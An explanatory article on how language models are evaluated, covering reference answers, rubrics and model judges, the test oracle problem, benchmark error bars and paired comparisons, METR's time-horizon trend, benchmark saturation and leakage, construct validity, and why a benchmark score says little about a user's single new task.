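# Evaluating language models with and without a reference answer: benchmarks, novel tasks and how users check outputs

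## Reference answers, automatic checkers and judgement

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a request, and evaluating one means judging how good its replies are. Companies that build models do this to compare one version with the next, and users do it whenever they decide whether to rely on an answer. How hard a reply is to judge often depends less on how difficult the request was for the model than on what the person judging it already has available for checking it.

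When a language model is asked to add 4,817 and 2,396, anyone who has the correct total, 7,213, can compare it with the model's answer. There is no such reference answer for a plan to enter the Brazilian market, written for a maker of garden tools that has never sold abroad. A reader can check that the distributors the plan names exist and that its cost table adds up, but can only form an opinion about the rest. Two years of trading might settle more, though luck can make a poor plan succeed or a sound one fail, for instance if the currency falls.

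The total in the first case is a *reference answer*, an answer that someone wrote or approved beforehand to compare the output against. *Ground truth* is what is in fact correct. A reference answer is supposed to match the ground truth but sometimes doesn't. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge from 2020, contain errors, so a model that knew everything would still lose marks.

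MMLU is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, run in the same way on every model. Some benchmarks are scored by a *checker*, a procedure that decides automatically whether an output is acceptable. When no checker is suitable, evaluators usually use a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, each marked as met or not met, from which they compute a score. *CL-bench* (2026) has an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria per task. One of them is that the response gives the production budget of a particular Star Wars film as $447 million net or $533 million gross. CL-bench uses a *model judge* to mark the criteria, meaning a language model that grades or compares other models' outputs. A *critic* is a person or model with the narrower job of pointing out specific errors. *Recall* is the share of the real errors that a critic finds, *precision* is the share of the critic's reported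 errors that are real, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct items that the critic wrongly reports as errors.

### A scale of checkability

Several other kinds of task fall between the sum and the plan. They can be ordered by how much people can decide about a good answer before they see the output.

When people can settle the correct answer in advance, *exact match* is enough to score a response. AIME 25, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, works this way because each problem has one correct number. Two programs can look completely different and both work, so the benchmark LiveCodeBench scores code with *executable tests*, which run a program on chosen inputs and check whether it behaves as it should. A program can still pass every test and fail on an input nobody tried.

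A *formal proof* closes that gap. Someone states a claim in a formal language, and software checks that every step of the proof follows by the rules of logic, so the result covers all cases. For example, the language Lean can be used to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Nobody needs to know the proof beforehand, but someone must check that the formal statement matches the intended claim.

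When a response can't be checked automatically, people have to agree on criteria for judging it, which is checking by *agreed rubric*. For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had professionals in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting write 80 tasks, each with roughly 15 to 60 criteria. One finance task is to write a memo on how a vaccine fund raised money on capital markets, and one criterion is that the memo mentions the risk to the fund's credit rating if it breaches its own liquidity policy. When two more experts re-marked 1,127 pairs of response and criterion, agreement was 0.912 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. That is very high, but it only measures agreement on whether a response meets a criterion. It doesn't show that the criteria are the right ones, and reviewers marked 41.4% of them as needing improvement at some stage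 of the writing.

In *expert preference*, someone who knows the field ranks several outputs without set criteria. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, collected such rankings, along with rubric scores and checklists, for six models' answers to 413 business problems drawn from real European cases. The experts did not know which model had written each answer, and grading the six answers to one problem took about five hours. Two experts ranking the same answers reached a Kendall's tau of only 0.34, which means they agreed on the order of about two in three pairs of answers, compared with one in two by chance. Averaging over many problems still gave a stable ranking of the models (150 problems were plenty for the rubric scores), but a user checking one answer to one problem cannot average out the disagreement in this way.

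At the far end there is *no agreed standard*. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) asked experts to score about 300 machine-generated product ideas on six dimensions, using the same detailed rubric. For ideas based on language-technology patents, agreement ranged from 0.48 on market size down to −0.23 on whether customers needed the product, where 0 is again chance and a negative number is worse than chance. The experts shared a written rubric but applied different standards. They were not scoring at random, since a model judge shown one expert's past scores predicted that expert's scores better than a judge shown other experts' scores. Agreement was higher when Hirota and colleagues compared only which ideas each expert placed in the upper half, but some of that is built into the measure, because two halves picked at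 random would already score about a third.

The market-entry plan, as the garden-tool firm would ask for it, belongs near this end, but a market-entry task can be given a reference answer. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, include one whose approved answer is "No Go". They authorised a single outside source for the size of the market. The client's files limit entry to exports and set a revenue target of 4,350 crore rupees (a crore is ten million). On a very optimistic view, exports could win 5% of sales to manufacturers, worth 1,750 crore, and 15% of the spare-parts market, worth about 1,300 crore. The total, about 3,050 crore, falls short of the target. A model that explores other ways to enter the market, such as building a local plant, risks reaching a different answer and getting a lower mark, although a firm making the real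 decision would probably want to hear about them.

### The oracle problem

Software testers faced this problem long before language models existed. To test a program, they need a way to decide whether its output is correct, which they have called a *test oracle* since 1978. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, give the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns "false". Checking that answer requires knowing that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

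Anybody can look up the rule for leap years. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker drew attention to programs whose correct results are not known in advance, because people wrote them to find those results. For example, when a program computes pi to more digits than anyone has reached before, there is no list to compare the last digits with.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, treats ground truth as an imaginary oracle, G, that always gives the right answer but that nobody can consult except in trivial cases. A real oracle, D, is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct (D(a) implies G(a)) and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct (G(a) implies D(a)). In general, no real oracle is both. Exact match is incomplete when it rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2". A thin test suite is unsound because it accepts faulty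 programs. When no automatic oracle is available, a person has to judge the outputs, and research on this situation mostly tries to reduce that person's work by using fewer and shorter tests and inputs that people can understand. This was the least studied part of the field, covered by 56 of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that Barr and colleagues collected.

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) notes that many systems have no easy-to-use oracle, meaning a way to tell whether an output is correct. Someone reading a model's output is often in this position and can judge it only by repeating the work that produced it. A second model can do that work, but this alone does not make the verdict better grounded. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of language models as test oracles and found that just over half of the oracles reached a verdict with no specification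 of what the program should do. They advise asking what evidence one would use to defend the verdict. The phrase "LLM as a judge" covers models that apply a written specification, models that apply criteria a person supplied, and models that rely only on what they learned in training.

Unlike the leap-year function, a summary may have no ground truth until somebody says what it is for. In *Contextual Evaluation of AI*, Doshi-Velez and Glassman give the example of a patient's medical history, which one reader wants condensed to find chronic conditions and another to spot possible bad reactions to a new treatment. A summary that serves the first reader well may leave out what the second needs. They conclude that tests before release can only flag problems. A good result doesn't guarantee that the output will suit the next user's purpose, so the user has to do much of the checking at the time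 of use.

How much of this trouble is simply missing information? Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, offers a way to divide it up. Let X be the request and Y the output that the person wanted. The *reliability ceiling* of the task is R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the wanted output and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty which the request removes. If the request settles everything, R* is 1. Otherwise the shortfall has two parts:

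1 − R* = δ_r + δ_u

The first part, δ_r, comes from facts that someone could supply, such as the garden-tool firm's budget. The second, δ_u, comes from matters of taste or perspective that have no fixed value, and extra context can't remove it. Majumdar calls a task fully verifiable when both are zero, as in arithmetic, and ideally verifiable when only δ_u is zero, as in medical diagnosis, where more tests can help. He calls a task unverifiable when δ_u is above zero, and he puts open-ended advice in this group.

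This is useful for the market-entry plan, because much of the difficulty in judging it comes from δ_r, which the firm can reduce by saying more about itself. But "verifiable" here means only that the right output is determined, even if checking it is hard or impossible. For example, the digits of pi are fully determined, but Weyuker's difficulty still applies to them.

### The asymmetry of verification

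In the 2025 post *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A hard sudoku can take a long time, while checking a filled grid means looking for repeated digits in the rows, columns and boxes. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much work to check as to do. So the sum at the start of this section was easy to judge because somebody had the total, not because it was arithmetic.

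Other tasks take more work to check than to do. Wei's example is a long essay full of factual claims, a case that language models have made common. A model can generate the essay in a moment, but each sentence may need its own search to check. A diet is even harder to check. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

Wei also counts a site like Instagram among the easy cases, since a team needs years to build one and a layperson can quickly see whether it works. A layperson can see whether photos load but not whether the site stores passwords safely, so the same output can be easy to check in one respect and very hard in another.

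Preparation can make answers easier to check. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and good test cases do the same for many programming exercises. For the request "name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players helps only a little, because a name missing from the list may still be right. Preparation also takes time. The professionals who wrote the tasks and criteria for Wang and colleagues spent 10 to 20 hours on each.

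Wei gives five conditions for a task to be verifiable in the sense that matters for training a model on it:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Solutions can be ranked from better to worse, beyond a bare pass or fail.

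Wei says that virtually all the popular benchmarks of the past decade meet the first four conditions. The market-entry plan fails the first two, and it also does badly on the fourth, whether the check is an expert's opinion or the firm's eventual sales. Wei uses these conditions to derive "verifier's law", which says that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. If he is right, models will improve fastest on the tasks where users need the least help checking outputs.

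### New tasks and uncheckable tasks

From here on, a *novel task* is one for which the user has neither a reference answer nor a record of how the model did on similar tasks. It may still be possible to check the result.

A new theorem is the clearest case of a task that is both novel and checkable, because nobody has the proof in advance but a proof checker can still accept or reject whatever the model produces. Wei gives a simpler example, in which AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions and improves them by trial, was asked to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side one. There was no answer key, but a short calculation shows whether the pieces in a proposed arrangement overlap and how large the outer hexagon is. This is enough to tell whether the arrangement improves on the best known packing, but not whether it is the smallest possible, which is harder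 to check.

The reverse, a familiar task without a reference answer, is just as common. Offices have long produced minutes of meetings, yet two people who sat through the same meeting can disagree about whether the minutes left out the important part. A consultancy writing its fortieth market-entry plan has plenty of experience with the task, and with the model too if it used one for the previous thirty-nine. It can say how often clients were satisfied, but it has no reference answer to compare the fortieth plan with.

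## How a benchmark ranks model versions

A company that has trained a new version of a model usually wants to know whether it is better than the old one. A benchmark can often show this even when it gives a poor idea of how good either version is.

### From questions to a score

A benchmark might consist of 1,000 exam questions, each with a reference answer. The evaluator writes one prompt for all the questions, decides which tools the model may use (such as a calculator or web search) and how much text it may produce before answering, then sends the questions. A script compares each reply with the reference answer and records a 1 for a match and a 0 for anything else. The score is the average of these marks. To test another version, the evaluator swaps the model and keeps everything else the same.

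Suppose the old version gets 800 questions right, for a score of 80%. Another 1,000 questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different score, and an error bar shows roughly how different. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out formulas that later work on the subject still cites. He treats the questions on a test as a random draw from an endless supply of similar ones. The *standard error* is then the typical distance between the score on this draw and the score on the whole supply. When every answer is simply right or wrong, it is

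SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

where s is the score and n is the number of questions. For the old version, √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) is 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% confidence interval, here from 77.5% to 82.5%. This only allows for the luck of the draw. A test full of badly worded questions can have a very short error bar.

### Two versions on the same questions

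The new version gets 830 of the 1,000 right, so it leads by 3 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap would combine the two individual errors:

SE(unpaired) = √( SE(old)² + SE(new)² )

The standard error is 1.26 points for the old version's score and 1.19 for the new one's, which gives a standard error of about 1.7 points for the difference. The 95% interval for the new version's lead runs from −0.4 to 6.4 points. Because the interval includes zero, a cautious evaluator could not say that the new version is better.

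But both versions answered the same questions, and the calculation above ignores that. Suppose the answers line up like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 780 | 20 |
| **Old version wrong** | 50 | 150 |

On 930 questions the versions did equally well or equally badly. The comparison depends on the other 70, which the new version won by 50 to 20. To use this, the evaluator gives each question a difference d, which is +1 if only the new version was right, −1 if only the old one was, and 0 otherwise. The average of d is the same 3-point lead, but its standard error is

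SE(paired) = √( Var(d) / n )

Here Var(d), the variance of the differences, is 0.07 − 0.03², or about 0.069, and the standard error is about 0.8 points. The interval is now 1.4 to 4.6 points, well above zero. The evaluator would need about 4,400 questions for each version to reach the same precision with separate samples.

Pairing helps because the versions mostly get the same questions wrong. If the draw includes many hard questions, both scores fall and the gap between them hardly changes. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, their scores imply that they would disagree on about 302 of the 1,000 questions, and the paired formula would also give 1.7 points. Miller expects some agreement even between unrelated models, so he calls the gain in precision "free". Pairing requires each version's result on every question, so when a company publishes only its average score, outsiders have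 to use the less precise unpaired calculation.

Miller uses two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show why counting benchmark wins can mislead. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics benchmark, while Dreadnought leads by 3.1 on a programming benchmark and by 2.7 on a multilingual school mathematics benchmark. But the programming benchmark has only 164 questions, and the multilingual one consists of 250 problems, each translated into ten languages. A model that can't solve a problem in French probably can't solve it in Thai either, so the 2,500 questions carry much less information than 2,500 independent ones would. After accounting for the benchmark sizes and the repeated problems, Miller finds that only Galleon's lead is too large to attribute to chance.

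Related questions can make the standard error much larger on real tests too. The reading benchmark DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For an Anthropic model, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 when grouping them by passage.

A model's score also varies from run to run, because models usually choose their words with some randomness. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Asking every question several times and averaging the marks reduces this variation. In an example of Miller's where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice removes a third of the variance, and asking four times removes half. More repeats can remove at most two thirds in this example, because the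 rest comes from which questions are on the test.

Published error bars often leave some of this out. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical standard errors are 40 to 60% too small. If a reported standard error of 1 point is 50% too small, it should be 2 points, and with errors that large, many announced improvements can't be distinguished from ties.

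### When the answer key is wrong

A flawed answer key lowers the scores but often doesn't change the ranking. Suppose the two versions really answer 800 and 830 questions correctly, and 65 of the 1,000 reference answers are wrong, the rate Lee gives for MMLU. A correct answer to one of those 65 questions earns no mark. If they are spread evenly over the test, the old version's score drops to about 748 marks and the new one's to about 776. Both scores are about 5 percentage points too low, but the lead shrinks only from 30 questions to 28.

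The order can change when the errors are not spread evenly. If 40 of the 50 questions that only the new version can answer have wrong keys, the new version loses 40 marks and the old version loses none. The old version then wins by 10, on a test with fewer mistakes than MMLU. This is plausible because people who write answer keys probably make the most mistakes on hard questions, which are also where a stronger model does better than a weaker one.

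Errors in the answer key also matter more near the top of the scale. With 65 errors, a model can score above 93.5% only by repeating some of them. It could do that because it saw the key in training, or because a closely related model helped write the key.

Faulty tests for program code have the same effect. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by OpenAI on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes from real software projects. According to the report, many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. On such a task, a version that fixes the bug in an unexpected way scores no better than one that can't fix it.

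### A trend that is firmer than its level

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tries to measure how fast language models improve from version to version. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a human professional needs, however quickly the model works. GPT-4, for example, has a horizon of about 4 minutes.

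Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR gets such a figure. It had software engineers attempt 228 tasks against the clock, typically about four attempts per task, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks there was no usable measurement, often because too few people succeeded, and an expert supplied a time instead. Each model then tries the tasks, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure. In its original method, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

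log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes. A stronger model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β). METR then plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and draws a straight line through the points. The slope gives the horizon's doubling time. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026), Jonas Moss put the doubling time at about four months, or an eightfold increase per year.

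The horizon of any single model is much less certain. *How to game the METR plot* highlights Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025. METR estimated its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, roughly an elevenfold range. Some of the human times are also clearly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data give 18 hours for the easy version of a task the contributor wrote and 10 hours for the hard version.

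In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis without treating the human times as exact. Counting the attempts in which people failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the usual spread between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which is under two weeks for a doubling time of four months.

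If every task takes people 2.3 times as long as METR recorded, an earlier model's 10-minute horizon becomes 23 minutes and a later model's 10-hour horizon becomes 23 hours. The later model's horizon is still 60 times as long, so the number of doublings between them is the same. If horizons double every four months, an error of this size moves the date at which models reach any given task length by nearly five months.

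A timing error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope of the trend. One likely cause of such an error is that more skilled people did METR's longer tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this. For example, the 4-minute tasks might have the right times while an ordinary professional would need 16 hours for the tasks recorded at 8 hours. Models that went from the short tasks to the long ones would then have made 7.9 doublings instead of the 6.9 METR counted, so the true doubling time would be about an eighth shorter.

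The past trend is also a weaker guide to the future than a straight line suggests. Moss fitted four differently shaped trends to METR's data, and they matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

A critic writing in the newsletter Transformer argues that the similar exponential trends on other benchmarks are weaker support than they seem, because many of those benchmarks rely on guesses about how long tasks take humans and the leading companies tune their models for all of them. Errors that the benchmarks share will not cancel out.

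In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the trend with horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for real work inside the companies. At a success rate of 80%, the horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. Naam had to convert scores on a different index into METR's units, which adds error, but only a very poor conversion would produce a factor of 33. The doubling time is well supported for tasks like METR's, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring, but it may not carry over to messier work.

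The 80% figures need extra care because, according to METR (2026), they are not fully independent of the 50% figures. METR's curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve can flatten and the model's 80% horizon can become shorter.

### Order without distance

Equal increases in a model's time horizon don't always mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how the difficulty of tasks for models rises with the time humans need to complete them. Over most of the range, each doubling of that time made tasks harder by a similar amount, but between 2 and 30 minutes difficulty hardly rose. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

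In other areas, the time people take on a task may be a poor guide to its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR tried the method on video-understanding tasks, it found little connection between how long people took and how often models succeeded.

Gregory Lewis, one of the critics they cite, thinks the problem is general. He argues that a higher score is evidence that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap doesn't show how much better, because nobody has a unit of capability to convert it into. On a test made of 500 multiplication-table questions and 500 olympiad problems, a model that learned its tables would go from 0 to 50%. If it then learned to solve a tenth of the olympiad problems, a far greater achievement, it would go from 50 to 55%. Changing the mix of questions would change both gaps but keep the three versions of the model in the same order.

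Lewis applies this to the time horizon too. If minutes of human work measured capability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined, which few people would accept. A doubling of the horizon is still definite evidence about which tasks the models can complete.

The ranking changes little even when the method changes a lot. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's formula to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, then applied a rival formula in which success falls exponentially with the time a human needs. The two formulas gave closely matching rankings of the models. A company choosing between two versions at the same price may need only the ranking. If the new version costs three times as much, the company needs to know how much better it is, which it has to judge from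 its own work.

### What breaks a ranking

A benchmark is *saturated* when the leading models score too close to the ceiling to be told apart. Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. For each, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the gap's standard error to get a ratio R, then computed an index, exp(−R²), which is near 1 when the models are tied and near 0 when they are well separated. By this measure, 29 benchmarks were highly saturated, with an index of 0.7 or more. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to have a higher index.

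The count of 29 depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' decision to use the square root of the number of questions in their formula instead of the number itself. They did this to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating. If a benchmark has 10,000 questions and the best model scores 95% and the fifth best 93%, their formula treats it as having 100 questions and gives an index of 0.70, just enough to count as highly saturated. With all 10,000 questions in the formula, the gap between the two scores is six standard errors wide and the index is practically zero. When they tried the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five bands, but the order of the benchmarks changed little. So their results are better evidence for how benchmarks rank by saturation than for how many are highly saturated.

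They also had to work from published averages. Someone with every model's answer to every question could use the paired formula, which might separate models that look tied on a leaderboard.

They conclude that keeping test questions private does not prevent saturation, since private and public benchmarks had similar scores. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If half of all benchmarks are saturated, four picked at random will include at most one saturated benchmark 31% of the time, so the comparison could have missed even a strong benefit from privacy. The result is a reason not to rely on secrecy alone, but it gives little reason to publish the questions.

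Most new benchmarks now saturate within months, according to a discussion by the research group Epoch AI. Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, names GPQA as an exception. Experts wrote and cross-checked its science questions in 2023, and he thinks it took about two years to saturate. He adds that a saturated benchmark still shows that models can do its tasks. However, it no longer helps anyone choose between the next two versions.

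METR's task collection has the same problem. Most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. Once a model completes nearly all of them, its horizon depends on the few long tasks that remain, for which human times are hardest to get.

*Leaked questions* can produce a false lead. If a benchmark's questions and answers are on the web, they may end up in the text on which a company trains its next model. If the current version already gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, about 150 would have to leak to create a false lead of 30, because it could already answer the other 120. The error bar doesn't show that this has happened. If the new version gains those 30 questions and loses none, the paired standard error is about 0.5 points, which makes the false lead look more convincing than the real one in the earlier example.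 Leaks also tend to favour newer versions, because their training text includes more of what people have written about the test.

In the report that Akhtar and colleagues cite, OpenAI found signs of this on SWE-bench Verified. Scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the software projects in training, and less its general programming ability. Evaluators can check for this by testing versions on a private set of new questions. If a version's lead disappears there, they have good reason to suspect a leak.

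*Differences in tools or effort* make a ranking unreliable because the scores then reflect more than the model. Akhtar and colleagues found that one benchmark can have several leaderboards with different set-ups and scoring rules, so scores from two of them may not be comparable. The amount of text a model may produce also matters more as tasks get longer. On MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, a model has to rebuild a working program without seeing its source code. Tom Adamczewski, who led the work, said the best models had failed on the hardest programs even with budgets of up to about a billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. He was uncertain, but his best guess was that they would succeed with a larger budget.

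If the new version had a larger budget than the old one, its higher score could come entirely from that difference. A company can rule this out by rerunning the old version with the new version's tools and budget, which costs more than copying the old score from last year's announcement. The company then has both sets of answers and can use the paired formula.

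## Why a benchmark score says little about one new task

A company choosing between two versions of a model often needs only a ranking, but a user who has just received an answer needs to know whether that answer is right. A benchmark score gives little evidence of this. If the model got 90% on a benchmark of 1,000 tax questions, its answer to a new tax question does not necessarily have a 90% chance of being right.

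This follows only if the new question is like a random draw from the questions on the test. A score of 90% on 1,000 questions has an error bar from about 88% to 92%, but that range applies only to more questions of the same kind, and the user's question may be of a different kind.

### Choosing the comparison group

Suppose 800 of the 1,000 questions are routine, such as whether an employee can deduct the cost of a desk at home, and the model gets 784 of them (98%) right. The other 200 are unusual, such as one from somebody who moved abroad in the middle of the year and received part of their salary in shares, and the model gets 116 of them (58%) right. Its overall score is 90%, but the employee should expect a 98% chance of a correct answer, and the person who moved abroad only 58%. Somebody who thinks their question is equally likely to belong to either group should expect a 78% chance.

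Of the model's 100 mistakes, 84 are on unusual questions. If a new version corrected only the 16 mistakes on routine questions, its score would rise to 91.6%, but the person who moved abroad would not benefit.

That person might want an even closer comparison, using only questions that involve both a move and shares. Statisticians and philosophers call the choice of group the *reference class problem*, and part of the difficulty is that closer groups are smaller. With 200 unusual questions, the 95% interval around 58% runs from 51% to 65%. If only ten questions involve both, and the model got six right, the same formula gives a range from about 30% to 90%. For a novel task, there may be no close group.

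Real benchmarks differ even more than the two halves of this invented one. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three collections of paid digital work. In February 2026 the best model matched or beat a professional on 74% of the tasks in GDPval, which experts devised for 44 occupations. The best score was 30% on APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects such as animating the features of a pair of earbuds. These scores are now out of date, and some of the spread came from different scoring rules and from software that Brand and Burnham thought was holding the models back. Still, a user who looked up how well AI did paid work that month could have found any of the three figures. The garden-tool firm's market-entry plan looks most like an APEX-Agents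 task, but those tasks took experts about two hours on average, and a model judge marked the answers against a list of facts.

### Whether a test measures what its name claims

A benchmark's name can make its score seem to apply to more tasks than it does. A test called "mathematical reasoning", for example, seems to cover any problem that needs mathematics. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test qualities they couldn't observe directly, such as personality.

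*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is exact match. A benchmark like this can fail if the word problems are a poor sample of mathematical reasoning or if the metric rejects good answers.

Researchers narrowed 46,114 conference articles down to 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark. Then 29 specialists answered a fixed list of questions about each article.

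| What the benchmark's creators did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Chose at least some questions at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Used exact match for at least some of the scoring | 81.3% |
| Reported uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

The low figure for random selection matters most when we use a benchmark score to predict performance on a new task. Miller calculates error bars as if the questions were drawn at random, but most benchmark creators didn't choose them that way, and many used whatever was convenient. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses AIME problems. Students take that exam without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, and a high score wouldn't predict how well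 a model handles large numbers.

About half of the definitions were contested, so two benchmarks for "harmlessness" may be testing different things. The 53.4% counts any article that offered evidence of validity, however weak. All these figures are approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review stops at 2024 and covers only academic conferences, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies published on their own.

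One way to test construct validity is to see which scores rise and fall together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics as its example. If MATH, FrontierMath and AIME all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, which is *convergent validity*. *Discriminant validity* requires that the scores also distinguish mathematics from other abilities, so they shouldn't track a test of, say, French vocabulary just as closely. The simplest model of this writes each score, measured from the average, as

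x = λf + e

where f is the shared ability, λ is how strongly the test depends on it, and e is whatever is particular to that test. A user's single task has an e of its own. A benchmark could measure f perfectly and the model could still fail the task, because of an obscure tax treaty or an ambiguous word in the request.

### How people generalise from what they have seen

Users usually guess how a model will do on a new task from what they have seen it do well or badly. Few look up how its score breaks down by type of question. In *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied these guesses. They told people whether one question had been answered correctly, then asked how likely a different question was to be answered correctly. They collected about 19,000 such judgements across 79 tasks from MMLU and another large benchmark,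 BIG-Bench. People generalised consistently enough that a language-processing program could predict their judgements.

The models' real successes followed a different pattern. When mistakes carried a heavy penalty, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people would choose to give it. In an invented example, a weak model makes obvious mistakes, so people trust it with only 20 questions, and it gets 19 right. A stronger model gets some hard questions right, so people trust it with 60, and it gets 51 right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 10, the weak model scores 9 and the strong one scores -39. The strong model may be better on every question, but it does more damage because people give it questions they would have kept from the weak one.

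Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4, so the result may not hold for the models people use today. People probably still generalise from a few striking successes, though, and the failures may have become harder to learn from. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found Anthropic's newest model at or near expert level in many areas and well behind people in others. He writes that the weak spots are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. A user who catches a model getting a sum wrong knows to check its sums, but what to check is less obvious after the model misjudges the tone of a website.

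### Companies' records of real use

Companies that build models also use them and can record how often the work succeeds. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated during their work to coding agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using software tools. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% in October without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

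The rates also depended on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. The 25% counts only successes without help, so the rest may include tasks that an agent finished after a researcher corrected it. The Rundown AI notes that in an earlier OpenAI report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed such help. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, therefore goes too far in reporting a 75% failure rate for the second kind of work.

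Records like these come from real work, but they cover only the tasks people chose to delegate. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they split their requests evenly between monitoring and serving code, the two rates above would average 52%. If they learned to make three quarters of their requests about monitoring, the average would rise to 65.5% with no change in the model. The earlier report's charts also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 20 fail and nobody can classify the other 40, such a chart would show a 67% success rate, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Tasks without a clear result are also the ones a user would find hardest to check.

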